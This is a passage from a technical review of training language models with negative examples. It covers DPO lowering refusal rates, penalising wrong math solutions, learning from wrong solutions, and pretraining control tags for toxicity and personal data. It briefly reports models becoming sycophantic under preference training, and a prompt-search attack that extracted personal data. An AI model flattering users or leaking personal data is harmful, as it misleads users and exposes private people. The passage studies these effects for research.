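Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both had the same label, a reward model chose between them. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and DPO penalised one of them.

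DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests. The models complied more often because the training made refusals in general less likely. The common trade-off between helpfulness and caution doesn't explain the drop, since nothing in these pairs favoured helpfulness.

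To fix this, the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but above that the rates fell again. Adding an ordinary training loss on the preferred answer also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. A third dataset, made up of human-labelled answers from many models, caused no displacement.

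The harm is specific to certain uses. DPO often improves general instruction following, where a good answer can be worded in many ways, and Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is mostly benign there. Displacement does more harm to refusals, and to mathematics, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found DPO tends to worsen mathematics and reasoning. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) still treats the fall in both answers' probabilities as a problem that needs a new loss.

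### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland give a second explanation, based on the squeezing effect that a penalty alone has on a softmax. This effect arises in DPO because the preferred and rejected answers share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, DPO penalises each rejected token in a context that includes the start of the rejected answer, where there is no preferred token to balance the penalty.

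Researchers ran DPO on small Pythia and Qwen models with 5,000 preference pairs, and tracked the probability of many kinds of text for 500 of the prompts. The preferred answers, the rejected answers, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely. To find what had become more likely, they took the model's most probable token at each position of the preferred answer. The average log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than ordinary fine-tuning had raised that of the preferred answers. DPO was strengthening whatever the model already favoured, good or bad, which may be why models sometimes start repeating phrases after too much DPO.

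Rejected answers written by a person or another model are often already unlikely, which makes the squeezing worse. Ren and Sutherland therefore fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, to make the rejected answers likely enough to penalise safely. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. Its lead shrank by the sixth pass.

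By their account, pairs that the model wrote itself are better because the model is already likely to produce them. The refusal experiment used such pairs and failed, because two samples from one model are often nearly the same answer. Training can therefore go wrong when the answers are too unlikely under the model or too similar to each other, and drawing both from the model solves only the first problem.

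### Does the rejected answer matter?

To avoid these risks of training on pairs, a developer might fine-tune only on the preferred answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested how much performance that would lose. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows their results with UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval 2 measures chat quality, GSM8K school mathematics and TruthfulQA truthfulness.

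| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 76.8 | 46.8 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 58.7 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuning on best only | 35.8 | 79.5 | 57.1 |

Raising the quality of the preferred answer from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Lowering the quality of the rejected answer from high to worst added 2.9 points, and a more controlled comparison with identical preferred answers showed a gain of only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Fine-tuning on the best answers alone came close to the best DPO result. Truthfulness is a partial exception, since DPO with the worst rejected answers beat fine-tuning by about five points on that measure.

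Pan and colleagues also proved that DPO nearly reduces to fine-tuning when the preferred answers are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model being trained, because penalties on a model's own random samples cancel out on average. In their experiment, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 35.8 for fine-tuning. But the rejected answers in that setup are whatever the model writes, so the result is weak evidence about rejected answers that somebody selected for a particular fault.

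*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that pairs can improve a model even when imitating the preferred answers makes it worse. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from weaker models lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu preference data, which relied on much larger models, raised it to 63.0.

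A toy experiment shows why training on the contrast between two answers can take a model beyond either one. A Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading in some answers. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned whether to use more or fewer headings, but the pairs set no limit on the change.

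The two papers disagree about how much it helps to improve the preferred answers, although both trained the same Tülu model. Geng and colleagues found little benefit once those answers matched the level of the model in training. Much of the conflict may come from the choice of test. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, raising the preferred answers from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.1 on GSM8K, and Geng and colleagues' average consists mostly of tests like GSM8K. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same pattern as Geng and colleagues in a full-scale open model. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered every score, while DPO on the pairs brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

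Wang and colleagues ran their checkpoint test separately on the upward and downward halves of each DPO update to find the effect of the rejected answers. On prompts like those in training, the upward half accounted for nearly all of the model's movement towards its final answers. On a different set of prompts, the upward half contributed more early in training and the downward half contributed more later. Removing either half during the period when it opposed the final answers lowered the model's win rate. If this holds for larger models, rejected answers matter most on unfamiliar prompts, which are also a harder test of whether the model has learned what to avoid.

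Training can also keep the rejected answers and drop the preferred ones. *Negating Negatives* (2024) does this because the preferred answers in harm datasets are often barely better than the rejected ones. It contrasts answers that people marked as harmful with the model's own output, which helps prevent collapse. It reports less harmful answers than strong baselines, at comparable quality. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) uses a different method and also reports stable training from negative feedback alone.

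### What else a pair teaches

A pair shows which answer is preferred, but not which difference between the answers matters. The preference data for Olmo 3 included 125,000 pairs in which a large model's answer was labelled as preferred and a small model's as rejected. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with the user, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo during DPO and stayed high through later reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs labelled by model size produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

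Training a model to avoid one fault can also push it towards the opposite one. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) trained three chat models to counsel clients who resist change. A counsellor can fail by arguing with the client or by giving up on the goal. The preference sets used for training had the same preferred answers and differed only in which of these failures the rejected answers showed. The researchers then compared each model's replies before and after training at 142 held-out points in counselling transcripts where a client argued against change. Training against arguing made every model worse at keeping to the goal, in every run, and made only two of the three more respectful of the client. Simply instructing the model in the prompt improved respect without making it worse at keeping to the goal.

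Using replies that gave up on the goal as the rejected answers had no effect. The models gave up in only 3% to 8.5% of their own replies, while they argued in 24% to 60%, so there was little giving up to remove.

### Conditions for useful pairs

Taking some rejected answers from the model itself helps more when the preferred answers are good. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of their data pairs this way, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good preferred answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Preferred answers can come from the model too. For safety pairs, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals the model was prompted to write, and chose the model's.

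The two answers also need to differ clearly in quality, though a wider gap doesn't always help. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, gains grew with the quality gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale and then levelled off. Pairs that preferred a 72-billion-parameter model's answer to a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model's made the trained model worse and lowered the probability of both answers. Even the rejected answers were much better than what the trained model could write, so DPO may have been penalising good behaviour. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 21 ways of choosing pairs by reward and found that training worked best when the rejected answer's reward was about two standard deviations below the prompt's average. Always rejecting the worst of many samples was less reliable.

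Variety among the pairs may matter too. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from a single combination of large and small models raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score by less than 0.2 points, while a mixed dataset raised it by 3.18 points.

Developers can counter displacement directly by adding a likelihood term, −λ × log p for the preferred answer, to the DPO loss. The term grows as that answer's probability falls, and λ sets its strength. A related method, DPO-Positive, penalises the model only when the preferred answer's probability drops below its value under the reference model.

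Training statistics are not a safe guide to behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, which used the model's own outputs, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly by the measure used in the DPO loss, and the margin reached 1.0. Its free writing did not change, even on prompts from the training set. The paper attributes this to a strong prior habit of complying and too little data. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1.0 means that the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has shifted by a factor of about 22,000, but a refusal that started at one in a trillion could become 22,000 times more likely and still almost never appear.

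## Learning from wrong answers in mathematics

Negative examples have worked best on questions with checkable answers, especially in mathematics. Training that only penalises wrong solutions has matched training that also rewards right ones. Other researchers also report gains from training models to imitate wrong solutions, with or without a label.

### A few hundred wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret's experiment on science questions gives the clearest measurement of how useful wrong answers are for training. They trained the negative head on wrong answers and the positive head separately on right answers, so they could vary the number of each independently. They scored each option by subtracting its log probability under the negative head from its log probability under the positive head, and took the highest-scoring option as the answer.

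The original model chose correctly 60% of the time. Adding a positive head trained on 6,615 right answers raised this to 66%, and subtracting a negative head trained on as many wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the second gain came from very few examples. Increasing the wrong answers from 64 to 128, which took only eight more updates, added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the right answers added less than one point on average. Between about 64 and 256 examples, one more wrong answer can add ten times as much accuracy as one more right answer. The right answers were barely needed, since the curve looked much the same when the original model replaced the positive head.

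A model can't learn much science from a few hundred wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge to answer correctly, but its answers didn't reflect that knowledge because it gave plausible wrong answers too much probability.

The researchers also compared different kinds of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt, "salt water" is a near miss because it is plausible but differs from the right answer in a small, decisive way. "Reduce the energy requirements" is an answer to a different science question, and "is playing the piano" comes from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. Near misses helped most, but even the unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%.

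The result with unrelated text suggests that part of the gain has little to do with the answers being wrong. A head trained on answers that ignore the question probably learns how likely a phrase is in general. Subtracting its score leaves a measure of how much more likely the question makes the phrase, which is a better guide to the answer. The rise from 70% to 81% is then a fairer estimate of what plausible mistakes add. On HellaSwag, the same method raised accuracy from 85% to 96%. But a language model wrote that test's wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so the negative head may partly have learned to detect machine-written text.

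These results are about telling right answers from wrong ones, and Hamdan and Yuret suggest using the two heads to check another model's answers.

### Penalising every failed attempt

Reinforcement learning applies wrong answers to generation. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of +1 or −1. Training then tries to increase

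P(right) − P(wrong)

where P(right) is the total probability of all the right solutions the model could write, and P(wrong) the total for all the wrong ones.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on each half of this expression separately. Positive sample reinforcement updates the model only on its right solutions, and negative sample reinforcement only on its wrong ones. The models made eight attempts at each of 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They compared both methods with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that use right and wrong solutions together.

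The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in a given number of attempts. AIME is a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
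| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right solutions weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training with penalties alone produced nearly all of the single-attempt gain that PPO and GRPO achieved. After training with rewards alone, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training when given 256 attempts at each. The AIME scores at 256 attempts show the same pattern but are weak evidence, since AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is only two problems.

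### Why right solutions gain from penalties

The probabilities of all solutions add up to one, so lowering the total probability of wrong solutions raises that of right ones by the same amount. With unlimited samples, the two halves of the objective, rewarding right solutions and penalising wrong ones, would therefore give the same average update. The difference in the table must come from learning in finite steps from a few samples.

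Suppose a problem has two right solutions, one by the model's usual method and one by a rarer method, and one wrong solution. The table shows the effect of a single update of size 1 on one sampled solution.

| | Right, usual method | Right, rare method | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| After rewarding the usual method | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| After penalising the wrong solution | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

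The reward helps more in one step, but it makes the rare method less likely, even though that method is also right. The penalty makes both right solutions more likely. Penalties stop once the model no longer writes wrong solutions, while rewards continue even on problems it always solves and concentrate its probability on whichever right solution it writes most often.

Zhu and colleagues derive how penalising a single token changes the model's logits. If the penalised token has probability p, its logit falls in proportion to p × (1 − p), and the logit of any other token rises in proportion to p times that token's own probability. The logits of the alternatives the model already rated most likely therefore rise most. The factor 1 − p also limits the damage to ordinary language, because when a wrong solution contains a word that had to come next, p is close to 1 and the penalty hardly changes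 that word's logit.

This is the same arithmetic as the squeezing effect, which does harm when a penalty falls on a rare answer and the model's most likely answer is no better. Harm is less likely in this training for two reasons. The penalised solutions are the model's own, so most of them are not rare. And if the probability moves to another wrong answer, the model starts writing that answer, the program marks it wrong, and the next updates penalise it too. This can continue until the most likely answer is right, provided the model gives a right solution a reasonable probability.

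Results from a second model give more direct evidence that penalties draw on ability the model already has. Qwen3-4B has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode off. Training with penalties alone raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with thinking mode on. Training with rewards alone did not improve the score, apparently because it reinforced the model's already dominant way of answering.

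With penalties alone, though, the model's performance noticeably declined after hundreds of updates, which did not happen when right solutions had a weight of 0.1. The experiments also used only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes penalty-only training as pruning, which works only if the model can already produce good solutions and is slow to improve its first attempt. Its own method keeps a strong penalty on wrong answers and adds rewards for right ones, with larger rewards when right answers are rare among the model's attempts.

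### Training a model to write wrong solutions

Ordinary fine-tuning on a wrong solution makes a model more likely to produce that solution, but it can also improve the model's mathematics. In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected GPT-3.5's attempts to solve school mathematics problems with the help of a calculator program. They added an instruction to each problem asking for a correct or incorrect solution, depending on the attempt that followed, similar to control tags in pretraining. At test time they always asked for a correct solution. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's average score on four tests. The training data for the last two rows included 10,000 wrong solutions.

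| Training data | With 2,000 right solutions | With 5,000 right solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions only | 55.9 | 64.2 |
| Wrong solutions added, unmarked | 63.4 | 65.0 |
| Wrong solutions added, marked | 64.6 | 67.4 |

With 2,000 right solutions, adding the wrong ones without any label raised the score by 7.5 points, and adding the label raised it by only 1.2 more. GPT-3.5's wrong solutions often contain a sensible reading of the problem and several correct steps, which a small model can learn from. In line with this, the more wrong solutions the model trained on, the better it predicted unseen right solutions. When Wang and colleagues used wrong solutions from a much weaker model, the scores fell to 52.7 and 58.0, lower than the score from right solutions alone, even with the label.

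The model also learned some of the faults. When it was trained only on right solutions, 3.6% of its calculator calls were faulty. This rose to 10.5% with unmarked wrong solutions and to 7.9% with marked ones, so marking them prevented a little over a third of the increase.

The wording of the labels made almost no difference. Average scores were 63.6 with the labels "correct" and "incorrect", 63.3 with those labels swapped, and 64.0 with two random strings. The labels helped the model distinguish two kinds of text, and they did this about as well when they were swapped.

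Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, trained models on wrong solutions alone, without labelling them as wrong. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, sorted the solutions by whether the final answer matched the answer key, and fine-tuned other models on either the right solutions or the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% on mathematics tests in both cases. On general reasoning tests, it scored 44.5% before fine-tuning, 51.4% after training on right solutions and 66.2% after training on wrong ones. The researchers attribute the difference to valid steps inside the wrong solutions and to their greater variety, which makes a model less likely to overfit.

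Tian and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors in each wrong solution, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics solutions, or 71%, in a category called "Evaluation System". *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories and defines this one as a mistake in the answer key or a failure to read the model's answer. If Gemini classified the solutions correctly, many of the "wrong" ones were right, which would make the advantage of training on them less surprising. Tian and colleagues also trained on questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, where only 23% of the wrong solutions fell into this category. After that training, the advantage of wrong solutions was about two points on unfamiliar subjects, compared with about twelve points on general reasoning after the mathematics training.

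Formatting may have inflated the larger figure too. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. A score that low means the test partly measures whether a program can find the answer in the model's output.

### Manufacturing mistakes

If near misses teach the most, a developer might want to produce them on purpose. Di and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earned the highest reward, with a bonus if a reward model rated its reasoning highly. In one example, the reward model scored the resulting wrong solution above a correct one. The researchers then used these wrong solutions as the rejected answers in DPO and the target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones.

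The target models had already been through reinforcement learning. The table gives their average over five mathematics tests and two science tests.

| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| DPO against ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO against convincing wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

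(The paper's own averages are lower because the paper divides the sum of seven scores by eight.) Only convincing mistakes helped all three models, which fits the earlier finding about near misses, but the gains were small, at 0.3 to 0.6 points. Training models to imitate wrong solutions, as Tian and colleagues did, made every model worse.

Labelling errors do more damage when a method penalises the examples, because penalising a correct solution that was labelled wrong teaches the model to avoid good work, while imitating it does no harm. In another experiment, Di and colleagues removed the requirement that the manufactured solutions be wrong, so some of the rejected answers could be right. They then applied DPO to a Qwen2.5-7B model that had not had the earlier reinforcement learning, and its mathematics average fell from 33.3 to 27.0. With the requirement in place, the average rose to 34.5.

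*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without an answer key. The model solves a problem, then writes an instruction meant to make it reason badly about that problem, such as telling it to act as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of each token in the solution with and without this instruction. Training penalises a token only if the instruction makes it more likely, and in proportion to the increase. A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, gets a weight of 0.3. Most ordinary words are about as likely either way, so they get little or no penalty.

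The average score on seven mathematics tests rose by 7.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 6.0 for Qwen3-8B and 2.3 for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-4B also used words such as "Wait", which often introduce a correction, about twice as often. The method needs a second term that keeps the model close to its frozen copy. When Pei and colleagues removed this term, training collapsed midway.

It is less clear that the model learned to avoid flawed reasoning specifically. Replacing the careless-reasoner instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles worked nearly as well, even though the articles contain no example or description of bad reasoning. The penalty may therefore apply to whatever the model tends to write when its prompt contains distracting text. The main tests also ran with thinking mode off, so some of the gain could come from restoring the self-checking that these models already do with thinking mode on.

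### When only failures can be trusted

For many tasks, a program can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, code that passes a few tests may still have bugs that those tests don't catch. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this asymmetry on answers from Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Checker | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
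|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | A few public tests | 100% | 21% | 91% |
| TACO (code) | A few public tests | 100% | 65% | 88% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Format and rule checks | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model itself, looking for errors | 96% | 46% | 13% |

Standard reinforcement learning rewards every answer the checker accepts, including wrong ones. Xu and colleagues only penalise the answers it rejects, using negative preference optimisation. They multiply each penalty by the share of the model's sixteen attempts that the checker accepted, so four accepted attempts give a weight of 0.25. If the checker accepted none, they make no update, because there is no evidence that the model has a better answer to shift probability towards. Unweighted penalties did worse.

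Across five tests, the share of problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved within sixteen attempts rose from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO. The penalties helped mostly when the model had many attempts. On CodeContests, they raised the share of problems solved within 512 attempts from 51.1% before training to 67.0%, while GRPO lowered it to 48.5%. On a single attempt, the penalties raised the score only from 25.0% to 26.9%, while GRPO raised it to 37.2%. A user who sees one answer would be much better off with GRPO, even though it had rewarded some faulty programs.

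The method also depends on the checker finding enough errors. In the sixteen-attempt comparisons, GRPO beat the method only on OlympiadBench with the 8-billion-parameter model, which caught just 9% of its own wrong answers.

### The case for prohibitions

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues from the success of negative training that developers should mainly teach models what people reject. The paper offers an argument and some predictions but no new experiments. It first distinguishes asking which of two replies is better from asking what is wrong with a reply. Cheng argues that which reply is better depends on who is asking, what they already know and how much detail they want, and that these considerations affect one another, so no finite set of comparisons captures them. Faults are separate and checkable, in Cheng's view, because a reply either does or doesn't state a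 falsehood, contradict itself or contain malware.

Unlike a list of faults, comparisons can also teach a model qualities that merely go along with being better. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, which is how Cheng explains sycophancy.

Cheng then argues that after enough prohibitions, almost any reply still permitted is acceptable, because each prohibition removes some replies and none restores any. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out a similar asymmetry in science, where one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirming cases proves it. On Cheng's view, the penalties in Zhu and colleagues' experiment work because the model already learned good solutions in pretraining, and training only needs to rule out the bad ones.

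Two findings support part of this. Xu and colleagues found that rejections were far more reliable than acceptances. Sycophantic agreement also rose while Olmo trained on preference pairs, which is the kind of side effect that Cheng describes.

The convergence argument is weaker because training doesn't behave like the list of rules it describes. A penalty changes weights that many replies share, so it can bring back something that an earlier penalty suppressed. When Razin and colleagues used DPO on pairs of refusals, harmful replies became more common. In mathematics, performance under penalty-only training got worse after hundreds of updates, which would not happen if the set of errors shrank steadily.

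Ruling out bad replies can also leave a set that is still almost entirely bad. "What is 3 + 2 − 1?" has one right answer and infinitely many wrong ones, so ruling out a thousand wrong answers still leaves infinitely many. Cheng describes errors as finite and good replies as open-ended, but the reverse is true of a typical mathematics problem like this one. Penalties work in mathematics because of other features of the subject, which conduct often lacks.

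### What mathematics has and conduct lacks

An answer key makes it easy to label every new attempt, usually correctly. Faults in conduct are harder to check because they often depend on context, just as preferences do. For example, whether giving out a customer's address breaches privacy depends on whether the caller is that customer or a stranger. Cheng's list of checkable violations includes revealing private information, but no program can check for that from the reply alone. Developers must rely on people or other models for the labels, and these miss some faults and flag some acceptable replies. In mathematics, penalties had little effect when the checker missed most of the errors, and did harm when the rejected answers could be right.

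Mathematics problems also have few right answers. Correct solutions to a problem reach the same final answer, so a program can recognise them, and a model that avoids penalties for long enough has usually found one. When the penalties are for bad conduct, a reply can avoid all of them and still be useless. For example, a model that refuses all requests breaks none of the prohibitions Cheng lists. Chen and colleagues' counselling models became worse at keeping to the goal of the session after being trained not to argue with clients.

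Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. That division is sensible for collecting data, but it's difficult to maintain in training. Penalising a harmful reply shifts probability to other replies, which may be helpful or evasive, and steering it towards the helpful ones requires judging which replies are better.

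The third advantage is that the model can already produce the right answers some of the time. Even before Zhu and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve nearly every MATH problem within 256 attempts, so there was usually a right solution that penalising wrong ones could make more likely. A pretrained model can likewise already produce some good conduct, since its training data includes many polite replies to rude messages. For rarer situations, a developer can check this before training by sampling the model many times and counting how often it behaves well. If it never does, Xu and colleagues' rule of making no update would apply, and the developer would have to supply good examples.

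Even where all three conditions hold, success is measured differently for harmful conduct than for mathematics. The strongest results for penalties in mathematics are on measures that count a problem as solved if at least one of many attempts, such as 256, is right. When the aim is to prevent harm, a single bad reply in that many attempts may count as a failure. A model that behaves well 99% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 92% chance of producing at least one bad reply in 256 attempts.

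## Tagging harmful text during pretraining

Most of the methods covered so far correct a model that has already learned to write harmful text in pretraining. A developer can instead place a control tag next to each harmful passage before pretraining, then train on all the text with the ordinary loss. The model still learns to write the harmful text, so the result depends on how the developer uses the tag afterwards.

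### Good and bad sentences

Earlier work had used control tags to steer a model's style. Korbak and colleagues tested them on three kinds of text people would not want a model to imitate. A classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, a second program counted personal data such as email addresses and phone numbers, and a third counted violations of Python's official formatting rules.

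They split every document into sentences, or lines for code, and put GOOD or BAD in front of each one depending on its score. This worked much better than using one tag per document. For toxicity, they tagged a sentence BAD if Detoxify's estimate was above 0.00056, a threshold so strict that many of the BAD sentences were probably harmless.

The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens of text. They compared tagging with ordinary pretraining and four other methods.

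| Method | Treatment of bad text |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Deletes the worst documents and repeats the rest |
| Tagging | Keeps it, with BAD in front |
| Unlikelihood | Keeps it and penalises its tokens |
| Reward weighting | Multiplies its loss by e^(reward/β) |
| Advantage weighting | The same, using the reward minus a predicted reward |

When the tagged model generates text, a program starts the text with GOOD and sets the probability of both tags to zero, so the model can't write BAD and then continue with harmful text. For code, the program blocks only BAD. The model writes GOOD before each line, and the program deletes these tags afterwards.

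Tagging reduced the average toxicity of the model's writing from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011, the lowest of any method tested. Filtering did slightly better than tagging on code formatting. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but had little effect on the other two faults.

Reward weighting hardly helped, perhaps because it still trains the model to produce toxic sentences. With β = 1, the setting used for toxicity, a sentence that is certainly toxic has a reward of −1 and a weight of e^(−1), or 0.37, so training makes it more likely at about a third of the usual strength.

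Filtering was therefore a strong competitor to tagging, but it reduced general ability more. On personal data and code, the filtered models' predictions moved further from those of GPT-3, a much larger model, than under any other method. On a set of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity models averaged 72.1 after ordinary pretraining, 71.4 with tags, 71.0 with filtering and 68.8 with unlikelihood. In programming, however, tagging lowered the share of problems solved, and only filtering matched ordinary pretraining when the model had a hundred attempts.

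In all three tasks, the tool that labelled the training text also judged the output, so the results can't reveal faults that the tool misses.

### Learning first and correcting later

Korbak and colleagues tested whether tags could be added later by pretraining models normally for the first 50% or 90% of training and using tags for the rest. On personal data, the final score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. When another model searched for prompts that would draw out personal data, it needed ten rounds to get as much from the model trained with tags throughout as it got in one round from a model trained with tags only late in pretraining.

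The comparison is somewhat unfair to late tagging, because adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary disrupted it for about the first 100 million tokens of training, and the shorter run had only about 300 million. But an older study, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), also found that later correction was incomplete. Further training lowered the toxicity of what models wrote unprompted, yet some prompts could still produce toxic text.

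Tagging from the start did not stop the model from producing bad text either. The most effective prompt for toxicity led to an average score of 0.96 with the ordinary model and 0.16 with the tagged one. But for personal data, the most effective prompt led to a higher score with the tagged model (0.058) than any prompt did with the ordinary model (0.036). That prompt was a list of made-up email addresses, which the tagged model continued. The tagged model was much safer on average, but a prompt that already contained the unwanted pattern could outweigh the GOOD tag in front of it.

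### A tag for the model to predict

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety from 0 to 5. They then inserted a token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random places in the unsafe passages, enough times to add 5% to their length. They did not add the token to safe text.

The model learns to predict this token like any other. If it fits the data exactly, it gives the tag a probability of about 5% within unsafe text and zero within safe text, so the probability works as a built-in harm detector. Unlike a tag that comes after a finished answer, this probability is available after every token, so a program can intervene while the model is still writing.

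The program is a modified beam search. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each with its most likely next tokens and keeps the most probable results. Suppose it keeps two texts and tries four tokens for each:

1. The program forms the eight extended texts.
2. For each one, it checks how likely the model is to write the harm tag next.
3. It discards the four with the highest tag probability.
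4. From the remaining four, it keeps the two most probable texts and repeats the process.

The rule only compares the eight texts with each other, so the program discards four even if all eight are harmless, and continues with the four least harmful even if all eight are harmful.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and combined the tag with other changes to the data. They rewrote unsafe web pages to explain the risks, turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and wrote moral lessons based on them. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after instruction training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals.

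| Pretraining data | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest web text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and the modified search | 8.4% |

The tag and the search together account for the fall from 20.0% to 8.4%. The last row adds both at once, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. The search can't run without the tag, but the tag might also help under ordinary sampling.

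A model trained with the tag only in fine-tuning complied about 30% of the time, and Maini and colleagues conclude that tags must be used from pretraining onward. However, that model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten pages, refusals or moral lessons. Those had already lowered compliance by almost 19 points, so they could explain most of the difference between 30% and 8.4%.

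Filtering the pretraining data to keep only the safest text made the model more compliant with harmful requests. Its average score on general benchmarks barely changed, from 42.8% to 42.7%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

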